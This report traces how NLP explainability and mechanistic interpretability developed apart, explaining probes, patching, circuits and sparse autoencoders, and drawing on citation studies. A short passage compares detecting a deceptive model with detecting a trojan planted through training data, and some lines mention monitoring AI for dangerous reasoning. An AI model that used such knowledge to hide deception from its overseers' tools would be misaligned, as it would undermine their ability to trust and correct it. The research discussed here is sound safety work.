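# NLP explainability and mechanistic interpretability: how two research communities grew apart and what passed between them

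## Two communities that study the same models

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. Much of it studies language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text by predicting one word after another. Developers design the training procedure but don't write the rules the model follows. Training sets the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, so anyone who wants to know how the model arrives at an answer has to examine it after training.

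Two groups of researchers have studied the same models, often with similar methods and for some years with little contact. The NLP explainability community grew out of the study of language processing, while the younger mechanistic interpretability community formed around circuits research and the safety of advanced AI. How far apart they were, and how much the younger group took from the older, depends partly on the people involved and partly on their experiments.

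### The two groups

The older group belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. This report calls its work NLP explainability. The work appears mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and at BlackboxNLP, a workshop that began in 2018. Some of these researchers want to explain single predictions, such as which words led a classifier to call a review positive. Others test whether a network trained only on text has picked up parts of speech or sentence structure. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of both groups by two researchers who had previously published on the NLP side, reports that focused analyses of this kind were appearing by 2016 and that the group still draws more on linguistics and automata theory than the other does.

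Mechanistic interpretability took its name from the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image-recognition networks that Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published from 2020. Some of them moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Many people from outside NLP, some from outside machine learning altogether, joined them because they thought advanced AI might endanger humanity and understanding it would reduce the danger. Researchers in the field shared most results on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum until mid-2023, then turned to general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops. They aim to reverse-engineer models, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists what they hope to gain: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internal mechanisms,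 predicting their behaviour in new situations, and extracting knowledge that humans lack. The paper contrasts an older question, why a model made one particular decision, with the field's own question of how a model solves a whole class of problems. This contrast fits attribution research well but fits the NLP work on linguistic knowledge badly, since that work also concerned general abilities.

The two communities have since become less distinct. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, describe research communities that once worked apart and have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

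### One sentence inside a transformer

Both groups mostly study transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. For example, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The likely next word is "great", or "terrible" if "horrible" and "hated" replace "incredible" and "enjoyed". The model thus classifies the review by completing it, and the gap between its scores for positive and negative words measures how firmly it does so.

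The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update these lists one after another. Each layer adds to what is already there, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain:

new list = old list + attention output + feedforward output

The attention output comes from twelve attention heads. A head moves information between positions in the text. At the final "is", it computes a weight for that word and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The feedforward part works on each position separately. An activation is any value the model computes along the way, such as the 768 numbers at "incredible" after the fifth layer. Activations change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once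 training ends. A gradient is the rate at which an output score, such as the score for "great", would change if one of these numbers changed by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all of them.

### What each method returns

*Attribution* gives each input word a score for its contribution to the output. In the film sentence, "incredible" and "enjoyed" should score high, and "I" and "this" low. Researchers can base the score on the size of the gradient at each word, or delete the word and measure how far the probability of "great" falls. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) tried the gradient method on film reviews with three recurrent networks, the type that transformers later displaced. For "I hate the movie", "hate" scored high in all three networks. For "I hate the movie though the plot is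 interesting", the simplest network's gradient scores gave no weight to the first clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. It labelled the second clause alone as positive, so the negative classification must have come from the first clause, which the scores had missed. Li and colleagues put this down to the gradient being a rough approximation in a highly nonlinear network.

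Attribution in this form covers only the input text, while a *probe* examines the model's internal activations. Researchers collect activations from sentences whose sentiment they know and train a small classifier on them. For the running example, it would return "positive" and a probability. The classifier also yields a direction in the space of activations, with positive words towards one end and negative words towards the other. Tigges and colleagues took such a direction from GPT-2 small and applied it to ordinary web text. For the words at the two extremes, it agreed with the sentiment labels of GPT-4, a much larger model, 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about sentiment but no evidence that the model uses it, a limit of probing that Ferrando and colleagues trace to NLP papers from 2018 onwards.

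One way to find out is *ablation*, which replaces a part's contribution with zero, with its average over many texts or with its value on another input, and measures the change in the output. In this example, the change is how far the lead of "great" over "terrible" shrinks without a given attention head. Tigges and colleagues ran a larger test on published film reviews that a 2.8-billion-parameter model had classified correctly. When they removed the sentiment direction at every word and layer, accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, so the model had evidently gathered sentiment from other words at punctuation marks.

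*Activation patching* swaps a value instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on the "incredible" sentence and saves the activations, then runs it on the "horrible" version with one saved value inserted at the matching place. If the output moves from "terrible" towards "great", that place carries information relevant to the answer. Repeating the swap everywhere produces a map with one number for each place. In GPT-2 small, the adjective and the verb stood out on this map, as expected, but the output of the attention heads mattered only at the second "movie". Papers define the terms differently. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reserves "patching" for values from a contrasting input and "ablation" for zeros and averages, while Ferrando and colleagues treat all of these as variants of activation patching.

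A *circuit* is a claim about how the parts at the places marked by a patching map work together. For this sentence, Tigges and colleagues found a circuit of nine of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads carry sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie". Others take it from there, or directly from the two sentiment words, to the final "is", where the model predicts the next word. As a check, they patched the whole circuit at the adjective and verb positions, and the prediction flipped in 97% of cases. When they patched only the sentiment direction there, it flipped in 58.3%. They thought they had probably missed some of the circuitry, and they had hardly looked at the feedforward parts.

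The last tool starts from a different difficulty. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the raw numbers in an activation are hard to interpret one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which usually holds several times as many directions as the activation has numbers. In the standard version, training minimises

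(reconstruction error)² + α × (sum of the strengths of all directions)

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, and α controls how strongly. For the activation at "incredible", an SAE might return a few dozen active directions with their strengths. A person or another language model then looks at other texts that activate each direction and proposes a label, perhaps "praise" or "word after *was*". These labels are hypothetical because Tigges and colleagues trained no SAE, though they did suspect that their single sentiment direction would split into several more specific ones. The reconstruction is imperfect, and Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding that its errors change the model's next-word predictions much more than random noise does.

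### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural, so the two groups can't be separated simply by their tools, with attribution and probes on one side and patching and circuits on the other.

In the narrow technical meaning, research is mechanistic if it identifies causal steps inside the network that lead from input to output. One example is the work on induction heads. When a model continues "ABABA" with "B", certain attention heads find an earlier "A" and work with others that pick up the token after it. Tests of inputs and outputs alone do not qualify, and neither does a probe without an intervention. Some researchers require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude induction heads because they are only one stage of the path. The broad technical meaning covers any description of a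 model's internals, so a sentiment probe qualifies even if nobody checks whether the model uses what the probe finds.

The cultural meanings sort research by who did it. In the narrow one, work is mechanistic if it comes from the community that formed around circuits and AI safety. The film-review study by Tigges and colleagues qualifies whatever its methods, because it was funded by MATS, a programme that brings newcomers into AI safety research, and supervised by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research, even the gradient scores that Li and colleagues computed in 2015. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many NLP researchers have adopted the label in this broad sense and note, with some irony, that it attracts students and grants.

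Researchers are still trying to settle on a technical definition of "mechanistic". Barez and colleagues require that the research deal with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. Sharkey and colleagues instead tie the word to the mechanisms by which networks generalise. In April 2026 the community still had no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Because this report compares two communities, it uses "mechanistic interpretability" in the narrow cultural sense unless the context makes another explicit. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by its lead authors. They place it on the mechanistic side if those authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, and on the NLP side if those authors have close ties to ACL interpretability research. This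 report uses the same test, although it works less well for people who belong to both communities.

### How to tell whether a lesson was passed on

When a similar result appears on the Alignment Forum some years after a BlackboxNLP paper, the dates, the citations, and what the later authors say they knew help show whether the lesson was carried over or relearned. A lesson counts as carried over if the earlier work was public in time and the later authors cite it for that lesson or say elsewhere that they knew it. It counts as relearned if there is positive evidence that they reached it without using the earlier work, such as an author's remark that they learned of the precedent only afterwards. Without evidence either way, the case stays open.

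Activation patching passed from NLP explainability to mechanistic interpretability, although the earliest papers were not always credited. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and one, at BlackboxNLP, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used it, under the name "causal tracing", to locate factual knowledge in GPT models, and Nanda's popular guide to the field credited the technique to them. That attribution alone could give the wrong impression that mechanistic researchers did not know of the 2020 papers. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-wrote both Vig's paper and Meng's. A year after the guide, a paper by Tigges, Geiger, Nanda and colleagues cited Vig and Geiger in its methods section but credited Meng in its glossary.

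A missing citation does not prove ignorance of earlier work. Authors may cite the version from which they learned a method, and popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Authors can also list a warning under related work and ignore it in their experiments, so a citation does not prove that they applied the lesson. Similarities between the two communities' work may come from a shared older source, without either having borrowed from the other. SAEs descend from research on sparse coding in the 1990s, and NLP researchers were working with sparse representations by 2018.

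## How the separation arose, from documents and testimony

Proceedings and workshop pages record when each community published and met, but it is harder to establish why the two paid each other so little attention, because nearly everyone who has written about it was involved. The fullest history, by Saphra and Wiegreffe, comes from the NLP side, although they discussed it with people from both communities, including Belinkov, Nanda and Olah. Their account is good evidence of what happened and in what order, but weaker evidence of what mechanistic researchers knew or thought, especially where it relies on short social media posts by annoyed people.

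The dates up to 2022 in this table come mostly from a timeline that Saphra and Wiegreffe presented in November 2024.

| Date | NLP explainability | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Analyses of linguistic structure in recurrent networks | |
| November 2018 | First BlackboxNLP workshop | |
| March 2020 | | First article of the Circuits thread, on image networks |
| July 2020 | First interpretability track at an ACL conference | |
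| December 2021 | | First article of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread, on language models |
| March 2022 | | Report on induction heads |
| 2023 | BlackboxNLP panel on mechanistic interpretability | Invitation-only workshop at MIT; first self-described mechanistic papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference |
| 2024 | | First workshop at ICML, another machine-learning conference |
| 2025 | BlackboxNLP shared task on finding circuits | Workshop at NeurIPS, a third such conference |
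| 2026 | BlackboxNLP Reproducibility Challenge | Second ICML workshop |

### NLP research before the circuits papers

In 2016, NLP researchers mostly analysed recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary of it forward. Some trained probes to find out whether that summary recorded grammar. Others looked at single neurons. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found one that tracked sentiment, and later papers linked neurons to syntax, bias or particular word sequences. Many of these studies changed a neuron's value to see whether the output changed too. When transformers replaced recurrent networks, the same researchers turned to attention. By 2019, they had found correlational and causal links between syntax and the attention heads of BERT, a Google transformer that much of the field studied.

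An even older habit was to treat meaning as geometry. The program word2vec, published in 2013, turned each word into a list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result near the vector for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this idea in steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Critics soon pointed out that some interesting properties of word vectors were unrelated to how well a model using them performed, and that word frequency shaped the geometry more than meaning did. Saphra and Wiegreffe think both criticisms still apply to methods that rely on similarity or correlation.

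Many of these researchers had trouble finding an audience until 2018, when the BlackboxNLP workshop began and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. Two years later ACL gave the subject its own track, "Interpretability and Analysis", in the main programme. When the first circuits article appeared in March 2020, NLP researchers already had specialist reviewers and regular meetings for this work, so they had little need to look for discussion on the forums where the other community would soon form.

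### A name from computer vision

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and the term first appeared in public in the Circuits thread. The aim of the thread's first article was to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", which are parameters set by training. Olah has confirmed more than once that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. A saliency map applies attribution to the pixels of an image instead of to words, and for a photograph of a dog it might highlight the ears. Saliency maps were then the main way of explaining image classifiers, and a series of papers from 2016 onwards had cast doubt on them. A circuits article would instead describe how early neurons that detect curves feed into later neurons that detect more complicated shapes. This was a new programme in computer vision, and the name marked a real difference.

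Language was a minor concern in machine learning at the time. Saphra had found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. A researcher trained on images could easily take "interpretability" to mean saliency maps. NLP researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods from vision, but they relied more on probes, attention maps, neuron studies and the geometry of activations. When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they brought the term "mechanistic interpretability", which distinguished their work from saliency methods, though these had never been dominant in NLP.

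Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion a historical accident. They argue that goals and methods that had been new in vision directly continued existing research once the circuits group applied them to text. Their argument is convincing for the general aim of relating behaviour to internal parts. Some of the vocabulary also existed already, since Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis used "mechanisms" for the algorithms inside a network. The argument is less convincing for the early results on language models, which included work that NLP researchers had not done.

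### What the circuits work added

Anthropic's first article, in December 2021, defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering the detailed computations of a transformer. It compared this to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program. According to the article, researchers had to explain how attention heads work together, as a programmer would explain how a program's instructions do.

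NLP researchers had described many heads before. Olga Kovaleva and colleagues, for instance, catalogued the regular attention patterns of BERT's heads in 2019. The Anthropic group explained how a head in one layer uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains the name "Marta Novak" and later the word "Marta" again. The model should predict "Novak", even if it never met this name in training. Two heads can do this together:

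1. At "Novak", the first head looks back one word and copies information about "Marta" into the list of numbers at that position. The list now records that the word before "Novak" was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", the second head searches for a position whose list records "Marta" as the preceding word. It finds "Novak" and raises the score of "Novak" as the next word.

The search works by comparing two short lists of numbers, a query from the current position *i* and a key from each candidate position *j*:

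attention score(*i*, *j*) = query(*i*) · key(*j*)

The dot means that the head multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so the score is high when they match. The second head computes its key for "Novak" from a list that already contains the first head's contribution. Without that contribution, the key would contain no information about "Marta" and the search would fail. If a researcher examined each head separately, one would appear to look at the previous word and the other at some earlier word for no obvious reason. The researcher can see the algorithm only by following information from the first head to the second. This second head is the induction head, and the March 2022 report is a study of such heads in many models.

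Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this went beyond earlier descriptions of individual heads and excited NLP researchers, some of whom have since built on the circuits framework. They also find that mechanistic papers more often use interventions to support their interpretations of attention patterns. The newer community's interest in how abilities emerge during training was less of a departure from earlier work. Saphra and Adam Lopez had studied the training of language models in 2019, and Cheng-Han Chiang and colleagues published an "embryology" of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, in 2020.

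### Forums and the argument against publishing

Many who joined after 2021 entered through MATS, and student societies at some elite universities discussed AI risk and interpretability over free meals. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, gave millions in grants. The newcomers rarely posted even preprints; they talked on Discord and Slack as well as on the public forums, and some met at closed workshops such as the one at MIT in 2023.

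Some members of the alignment community opposed publication on principle. They worried that a discovery about how a network learns or stores something might also help developers build more capable networks, and that publishing it would bring dangerous systems closer if developers could use it sooner than safety researchers could. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 discussion by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan for this concern, and note that others in the community argued for more contact with academics.

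The concern can explain why some results stayed in private channels, but not why people posted freely on LessWrong and still avoided ACL conferences, since AI developers can read a public forum as easily as a conference paper. Those authors more likely avoided ACL out of habit and convenience. ACL's rules were also an obstacle. To protect anonymous review, ACL for years restricted when authors could post preprints of papers they meant to submit, which did not suit a community used to sharing results immediately. ACL dropped the restriction in 2024, and BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) allows preprints regardless of date.

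According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers did not know that a second community was growing outside the usual venues. As members of the NLP community, they are well placed to report this. They also suggest that mechanistic researchers may have assumed NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

### The complaints of 2023 and the BlackboxNLP panel

Contact and friction both increased in 2023, when mechanistic papers began to appear at academic conferences. Responding on Twitter to a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others about reading and controlling a model's representations, Belinkov called it important work but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".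 Yoav Artzi was reminded of an example involving Florida in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. He thought the ability under discussion was probably not new, though current models probably had much more of it. Michael Saxon wrote that a group of people studying language models ignored the ACL literature.

These posts make different criticisms. Belinkov's is the most serious, because a new method can beat a weak baseline and still perform worse than one already published. Artzi's is about who reported a finding first, and doesn't address whether the later work improved on it. Andreas was joking and named no paper. The paper Belinkov criticised was about whole representations, not circuits, so his complaint was directed at safety-oriented interpretability more widely. The posts show that several established NLP researchers saw the same fault within about a year. They don't show how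 common it was, because people rarely post complaints about papers that cite earlier work properly.

Belinkov also asked mechanistic researchers to submit their work to BlackboxNLP even if they disagreed with other approaches, and wrote that it had been the largest NLP workshop for several years. In December 2023, he and his fellow organisers held a panel there on mechanistic interpretability, with mechanistic researchers among the speakers. The panel discussed the divide, and Nanda conceded that his community's new efforts to publish in peer-reviewed venues had not extended to the specialist NLP ones. His concession is stronger evidence than the complaints because he was speaking about his own community.

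There were exceptions, such as a paper by Nanda and colleagues on linear representations in sequence models, which appears in the proceedings of that same workshop. But when Wiegreffe presented the history at BlackboxNLP a year later, she and Saphra still wrote in their slides that mechanistic researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or the workshop, despite the outreach.

### Old ideas under new names

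The charge of reinvention had also come from inside the safety community. In early 2023 one of its researchers listed ideas that the community had, in the researcher's words, "reinvented, reframed, or renamed". The list named particular papers, and other members of the community responded to it, so readers can check the charge case by case.

**Superposition.** Olah and colleagues had described single neurons that respond to several unrelated things in 2017, and in 2020 they called them polysemantic. They suspected that such neurons arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The critic pointed out that machine-learning researchers had discussed "entangled" representations, in which a single neuron mixes several underlying factors, since at least 2012. NLP had an even closer precedent. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora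 and colleagues studied the vectors of words with several senses and found that each was roughly a weighted sum of one vector per sense:

vector(spring) ≈ α₁ · vector(season) + α₂ · vector(coil) + α₃ · vector(water source)

They called such words polysemous and their senses superposed. The circuits article of 2020 mentioned entanglement but cited nothing for it.

Entanglement and superposition overlap but are not identical, because only superposition requires a representation to contain more factors than dimensions. Nor should the idea be counted as relearned, since the critic accepted that Olah and colleagues appeared to know the entanglement literature and found a much fuller discussion of earlier work in a 2022 paper from the same group. The evidence supports a charge of poor citation in 2020, but it is still unclear whether the group took the idea from earlier papers or arrived at it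 independently.

**Contrastive probing.** In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe to judge whether statements are true without telling it which ones were. They paired each statement with its opposite. If *p*⁺ is the probability of truth that the probe assigns to the first version and *p*⁻ the probability it assigns to the second, training minimises

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

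The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues called the method "contrast-consistent search" and described it as unsupervised. The critic would have preferred "contrastive probing" and "self-supervised", because somebody has to construct the pairs, but admitted that these were nitpicks. The critic's more serious objection was that the paper called its classifier a probe but did not discuss the literature on probing, where at least one earlier paper had tried probes without supervision. The critic did not cite an earlier paper that used the same training objective, so there is no evidence that Burns and colleagues repeated a known method.

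Someone who works out a circuit by hand first guesses what algorithm the network follows, then tests the guess. The critic compared the first step to program synthesis, the established field that tries to generate programs automatically from descriptions or examples of their behaviour. Its textbooks describe how hard the task is and how badly it scales to large problems. Even translating between languages such as Python and Java is only partly automatic, though both are far easier to read than a neural network. The critic concluded that successes on toy problems, where a person can write the program by hand, give little reason to expect success on real ones.

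One respondent called the connection possible but far from obvious, and thought it "far too strong" to call it reinvention. The respondent is right about the label, since two problems can share a difficulty without either field having copied the other. The respondent also pointed out that in many sciences, studying toy problems has led to theories that solved real ones. The critic agreed, but saw no clear trend towards competitive practical tools after six years of circuits research.

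**Deception and trojans.** A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data, and that a particular trigger sets off. The critic thought that finding a deceptive model was almost the same technical problem as finding a trojan. Another member of the community called this a big stretch, because a trojan makes a model behave wildly differently once the trigger appears, while deception depends on how the model reasons and may never produce such a sharp change. They disagreed about how similar the two problems are, which had little to do with ignored literature, since the critic said that many safety researchers already knew of the connection.

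A reader who agreed with the list suggested a further case, which may be the most convincing. In 2022 safety researchers published causal scrubbing, a test of whether a proposed explanation of a network is correct. The researcher replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference, then checks whether the network still performs as well. Since 2020 Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had been publishing on causal abstraction, which asks whether interventions on a simple high-level model have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Both methods test an explanation by making interventions it permits. But the reader admitted not having looked closely, and similar aims do not prove that the newer method duplicated the older one.

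A more general defence was that reframing and reinvention are useful in themselves. One participant distinguished between groups that work on the same topic with different terms and ways of thinking, which is normal in any science, and a group that has cut itself off, causing confusion or wasted effort. The participant argued that to show the second, a critic would have to find a paper that presented something already published as new, or a concrete example of avoidable confusion. Two papers on the same concept seldom do exactly the same technical work, and nobody can read everything.

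By that standard, the list does not prove waste. The critic did report being confused and held back by the difference in terms, and claimed that the entanglement literature had produced useful ways of building networks that are easier to interpret from the start, while the safety community had produced few. The defence also has a gap. A new frame can be valuable with or without citations to earlier work, so its value does not excuse omitting them. Without those citations, a newcomer to superposition would not know to search for "entanglement" and would miss any methods published under that name.

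### Shared venues and a wider label

After 2023 the communities began to meet more often, though each kept its own workshops. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, in 2024, had Nanda, Lawrence Chan and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark among its organisers, alongside Mor Geva, an NLP researcher, and Geiger, who had published at BlackboxNLP in 2020. The workshop was held at NeurIPS in 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's announcement, invited work at any stage, including papers that ICML had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS. The workshop can take these because it is non-archival, which means that a paper presented there does not count as published and its authors can still submit it elsewhere. BlackboxNLP takes short non-archival abstracts on similar terms, but it publishes full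 papers in the ACL's permanent collection. The different formats may help keep the meetings separate, because an author who wants quick discussion before a machine-learning deadline gains little from an ACL publication.

NLP venues now cover mechanistic interpretability. BlackboxNLP lists it among its topics and in 2025 ran a shared task on finding circuits, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes as a community-wide comparison of mechanistic methods. Underline's page of recordings from the European branch of the ACL, *EACL 2026 Main Conference* (2026), lists a survey of "mechanistic interpretability for NLP" by Belinkov, David Bau and others. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2026) brought one of the best-known tasks in circuits research to the ACL's main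 annual meeting. The task requires a model to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

The organisers of the ninth BlackboxNLP, scheduled for 28 October in Budapest, made reliability a special theme (BlackboxNLP, 2026). For the Reproducibility Challenge, they asked participants to test how robust a published result was. Participants could strengthen the baselines, remove parts of the method to see which ones produced the gains, try other models, datasets or languages, or change the measure of success. The organisers said they wanted to enrich earlier research, not question its validity, and they welcomed negative results, which are usually hard to publish.

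The challenge's seven references show how far the two literatures had mixed by 2026. Two are LessWrong posts. In a 2024 post, Wes Gurnee reports that the errors SAEs make when they reconstruct activations are unusually harmful to the model. In a 2026 post, Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda find a recent tool called activation oracles hard to use. The references also include a 2021 paper on an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a 2025 paper on methods that return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and Nanda's 2023 BlackboxNLP paper. An NLP workshop thus treated forum posts as literature that its participants should know and check. This is only a small piece of evidence, from organisers who had been trying to bring the communities together for years, but it suggests that NLP researchers were reading the forums, which the complaints of 2023 did not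 cover.

As the communities mixed, the label "mechanistic interpretability" came to cover more kinds of work. Its boundary was already unclear in 2022, when Nanda wrote a guide to the field. He gave no strict technical definition and wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts in a model, even though ROME uses activation patching. While NLP researchers took up the label, mechanistic researchers began using gradient-based attribution, although Olah had coined the term to distance his work from such methods. Andreas remarked in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network.

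By 2026 many researchers used "mech interp" in the broad technical sense, for any work on a model's internals. Some now call the original aim, to reverse-engineer a network, "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. This distinction became more useful after a prominent part of the field turned to more pragmatic goals in December 2025. The change in meaning makes older texts easy to misread. Someone who wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability could expose a deceptive model probably meant that researchers would recover the model's algorithm in a form people can follow. A reader who learned the term in 2026 might take the same claim to mean that a probe for deception would be enough.

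## What citation counts and surveys show

The complaints of 2023 came from a handful of researchers. Counts of papers and citations could show whether they had noticed a general pattern. Several teams have published such counts, but they were studying other questions, such as how useful interpretability is to NLP or which AI topics are growing fastest, so their figures are only indirect evidence about the separation.

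### Citations to interpretability within NLP

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) uses a citation graph to measure how much interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. The graph starts with 9,248 papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences, and adds the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, using data from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. In total, it contains 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

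Both conferences sort papers into tracks, including one for interpretability since 2020. Papers published elsewhere have no track, so the team trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. On 556 papers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the classifier was always right when it labelled a paper as interpretability, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. Counts that rely on it are therefore likely to be too low.

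The track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, a 77.8% rise that was the largest among tracks that existed throughout the period. Part of the rise may come from how Mosbach and colleagues categorised papers, because they also counted an EMNLP 2023 track on language modelling and the analysis of language models. Their definition is also broad, covering studies of a model's behaviour and robustness as well as its internals.

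A few famous papers collect most of the citations in any field, which makes averages misleading. The team therefore used the citation success index:

CSI(A, B) = probability that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B

Suppose the papers in group A have 2, 10 and 50 citations and those in group B have 1, 8 and 400. Group A's paper has more citations in five of the nine pairs, so the index is about 56%, although group B has far more citations in total. For papers published in 2023, interpretability scored 57.1% against machine translation, a modest lead given that two equally cited groups would score about 50%. Only the ethics and large language model (LLM) tracks beat interpretability that year.

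Many of these citations came from outside the subfield. Among ACL and EMNLP papers whose track was known, interpretability papers received 2,283 citations, only 37.1% of which came from other interpretability papers. Interpretability accounted for 11.2% of references in the LLM track and 1.3% in the sentiment analysis track. Other subfields also draw many citations from outside. Still, the literature that mechanistic researchers were accused of ignoring was well known within NLP.

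### What NLP researchers said in 2024

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of the 138, 133 considered interpretability research important. Among those outside the subfield, 60% said it gave them ideas for their own research and 65% said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought that without interpretability research, NLP would still have progressed over the previous five years, but more slowly.

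Respondents who worked on interpretability, those who read more about it than about other topics, and those who often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. They may know its weaknesses better, or they may have been judging the average paper while outsiders had read only the famous ones. The survey can't separate these explanations, but the pattern is evidence against specialists having inflated the result. Self-selection is a bigger worry, since people with no interest in the subject had little reason to answer. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only five respondents were full professors.

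Some respondents named mechanistic papers or blog posts among the works that had influenced them. The influential works the team discusses include Anthropic's 2021 article, which describes a "residual stream" that every layer reads from and writes to, and the 2023 paper that found a circuit for indirect object identification. So by spring 2024 some NLP researchers were reading mechanistic work. The survey does not show whether mechanistic researchers were reading NLP work, which is what Belinkov and others had complained about.

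### Which methods researchers use

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) compared interpretability methods inside and outside NLP. Searches on Semantic Scholar returned 14,676 papers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, read the titles and abstracts, kept 2,009 as relevant and labelled the method each paper used. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the labels for each property.

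The table gives the percentage of papers in each method family for the two years to mid-2024. "Other fields" are mainly medicine, psychology, neuroscience and the social sciences. Calderon and Reichart counted LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods with easy-to-use software, separately from the rest.

| Method family | NLP, no LLM | NLP, with LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, with LLM |
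|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Probing | 11.4 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Mechanistic methods | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Clustering | 3.4 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 2.6 |
| Explanations in words | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |

Mechanistic methods, which here include patching and SAEs, were four to six times as common in NLP as in other fields. Calderon and Reichart suggest that people who use models without building them care mostly about how inputs lead to outputs, and choose methods with convenient software. Neuroscience is an exception, where 64% of the papers over the past decade used probing, typically to compare a model's activations with brain activity.

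Within NLP, attribution fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, so it was still common when the circuits researchers turned to language. The claim that saliency methods never dominated NLP needs qualifying, because attribution was the largest single family of methods in this sample, though other methods together outnumbered it.

This study separates NLP from the fields that apply its models, so it does not isolate the mechanistic community. If the search found a circuits paper by a newcomer from the MATS programme, the paper would probably be labelled as NLP, as would a BlackboxNLP paper that used the same method.

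### How much mechanistic research there is

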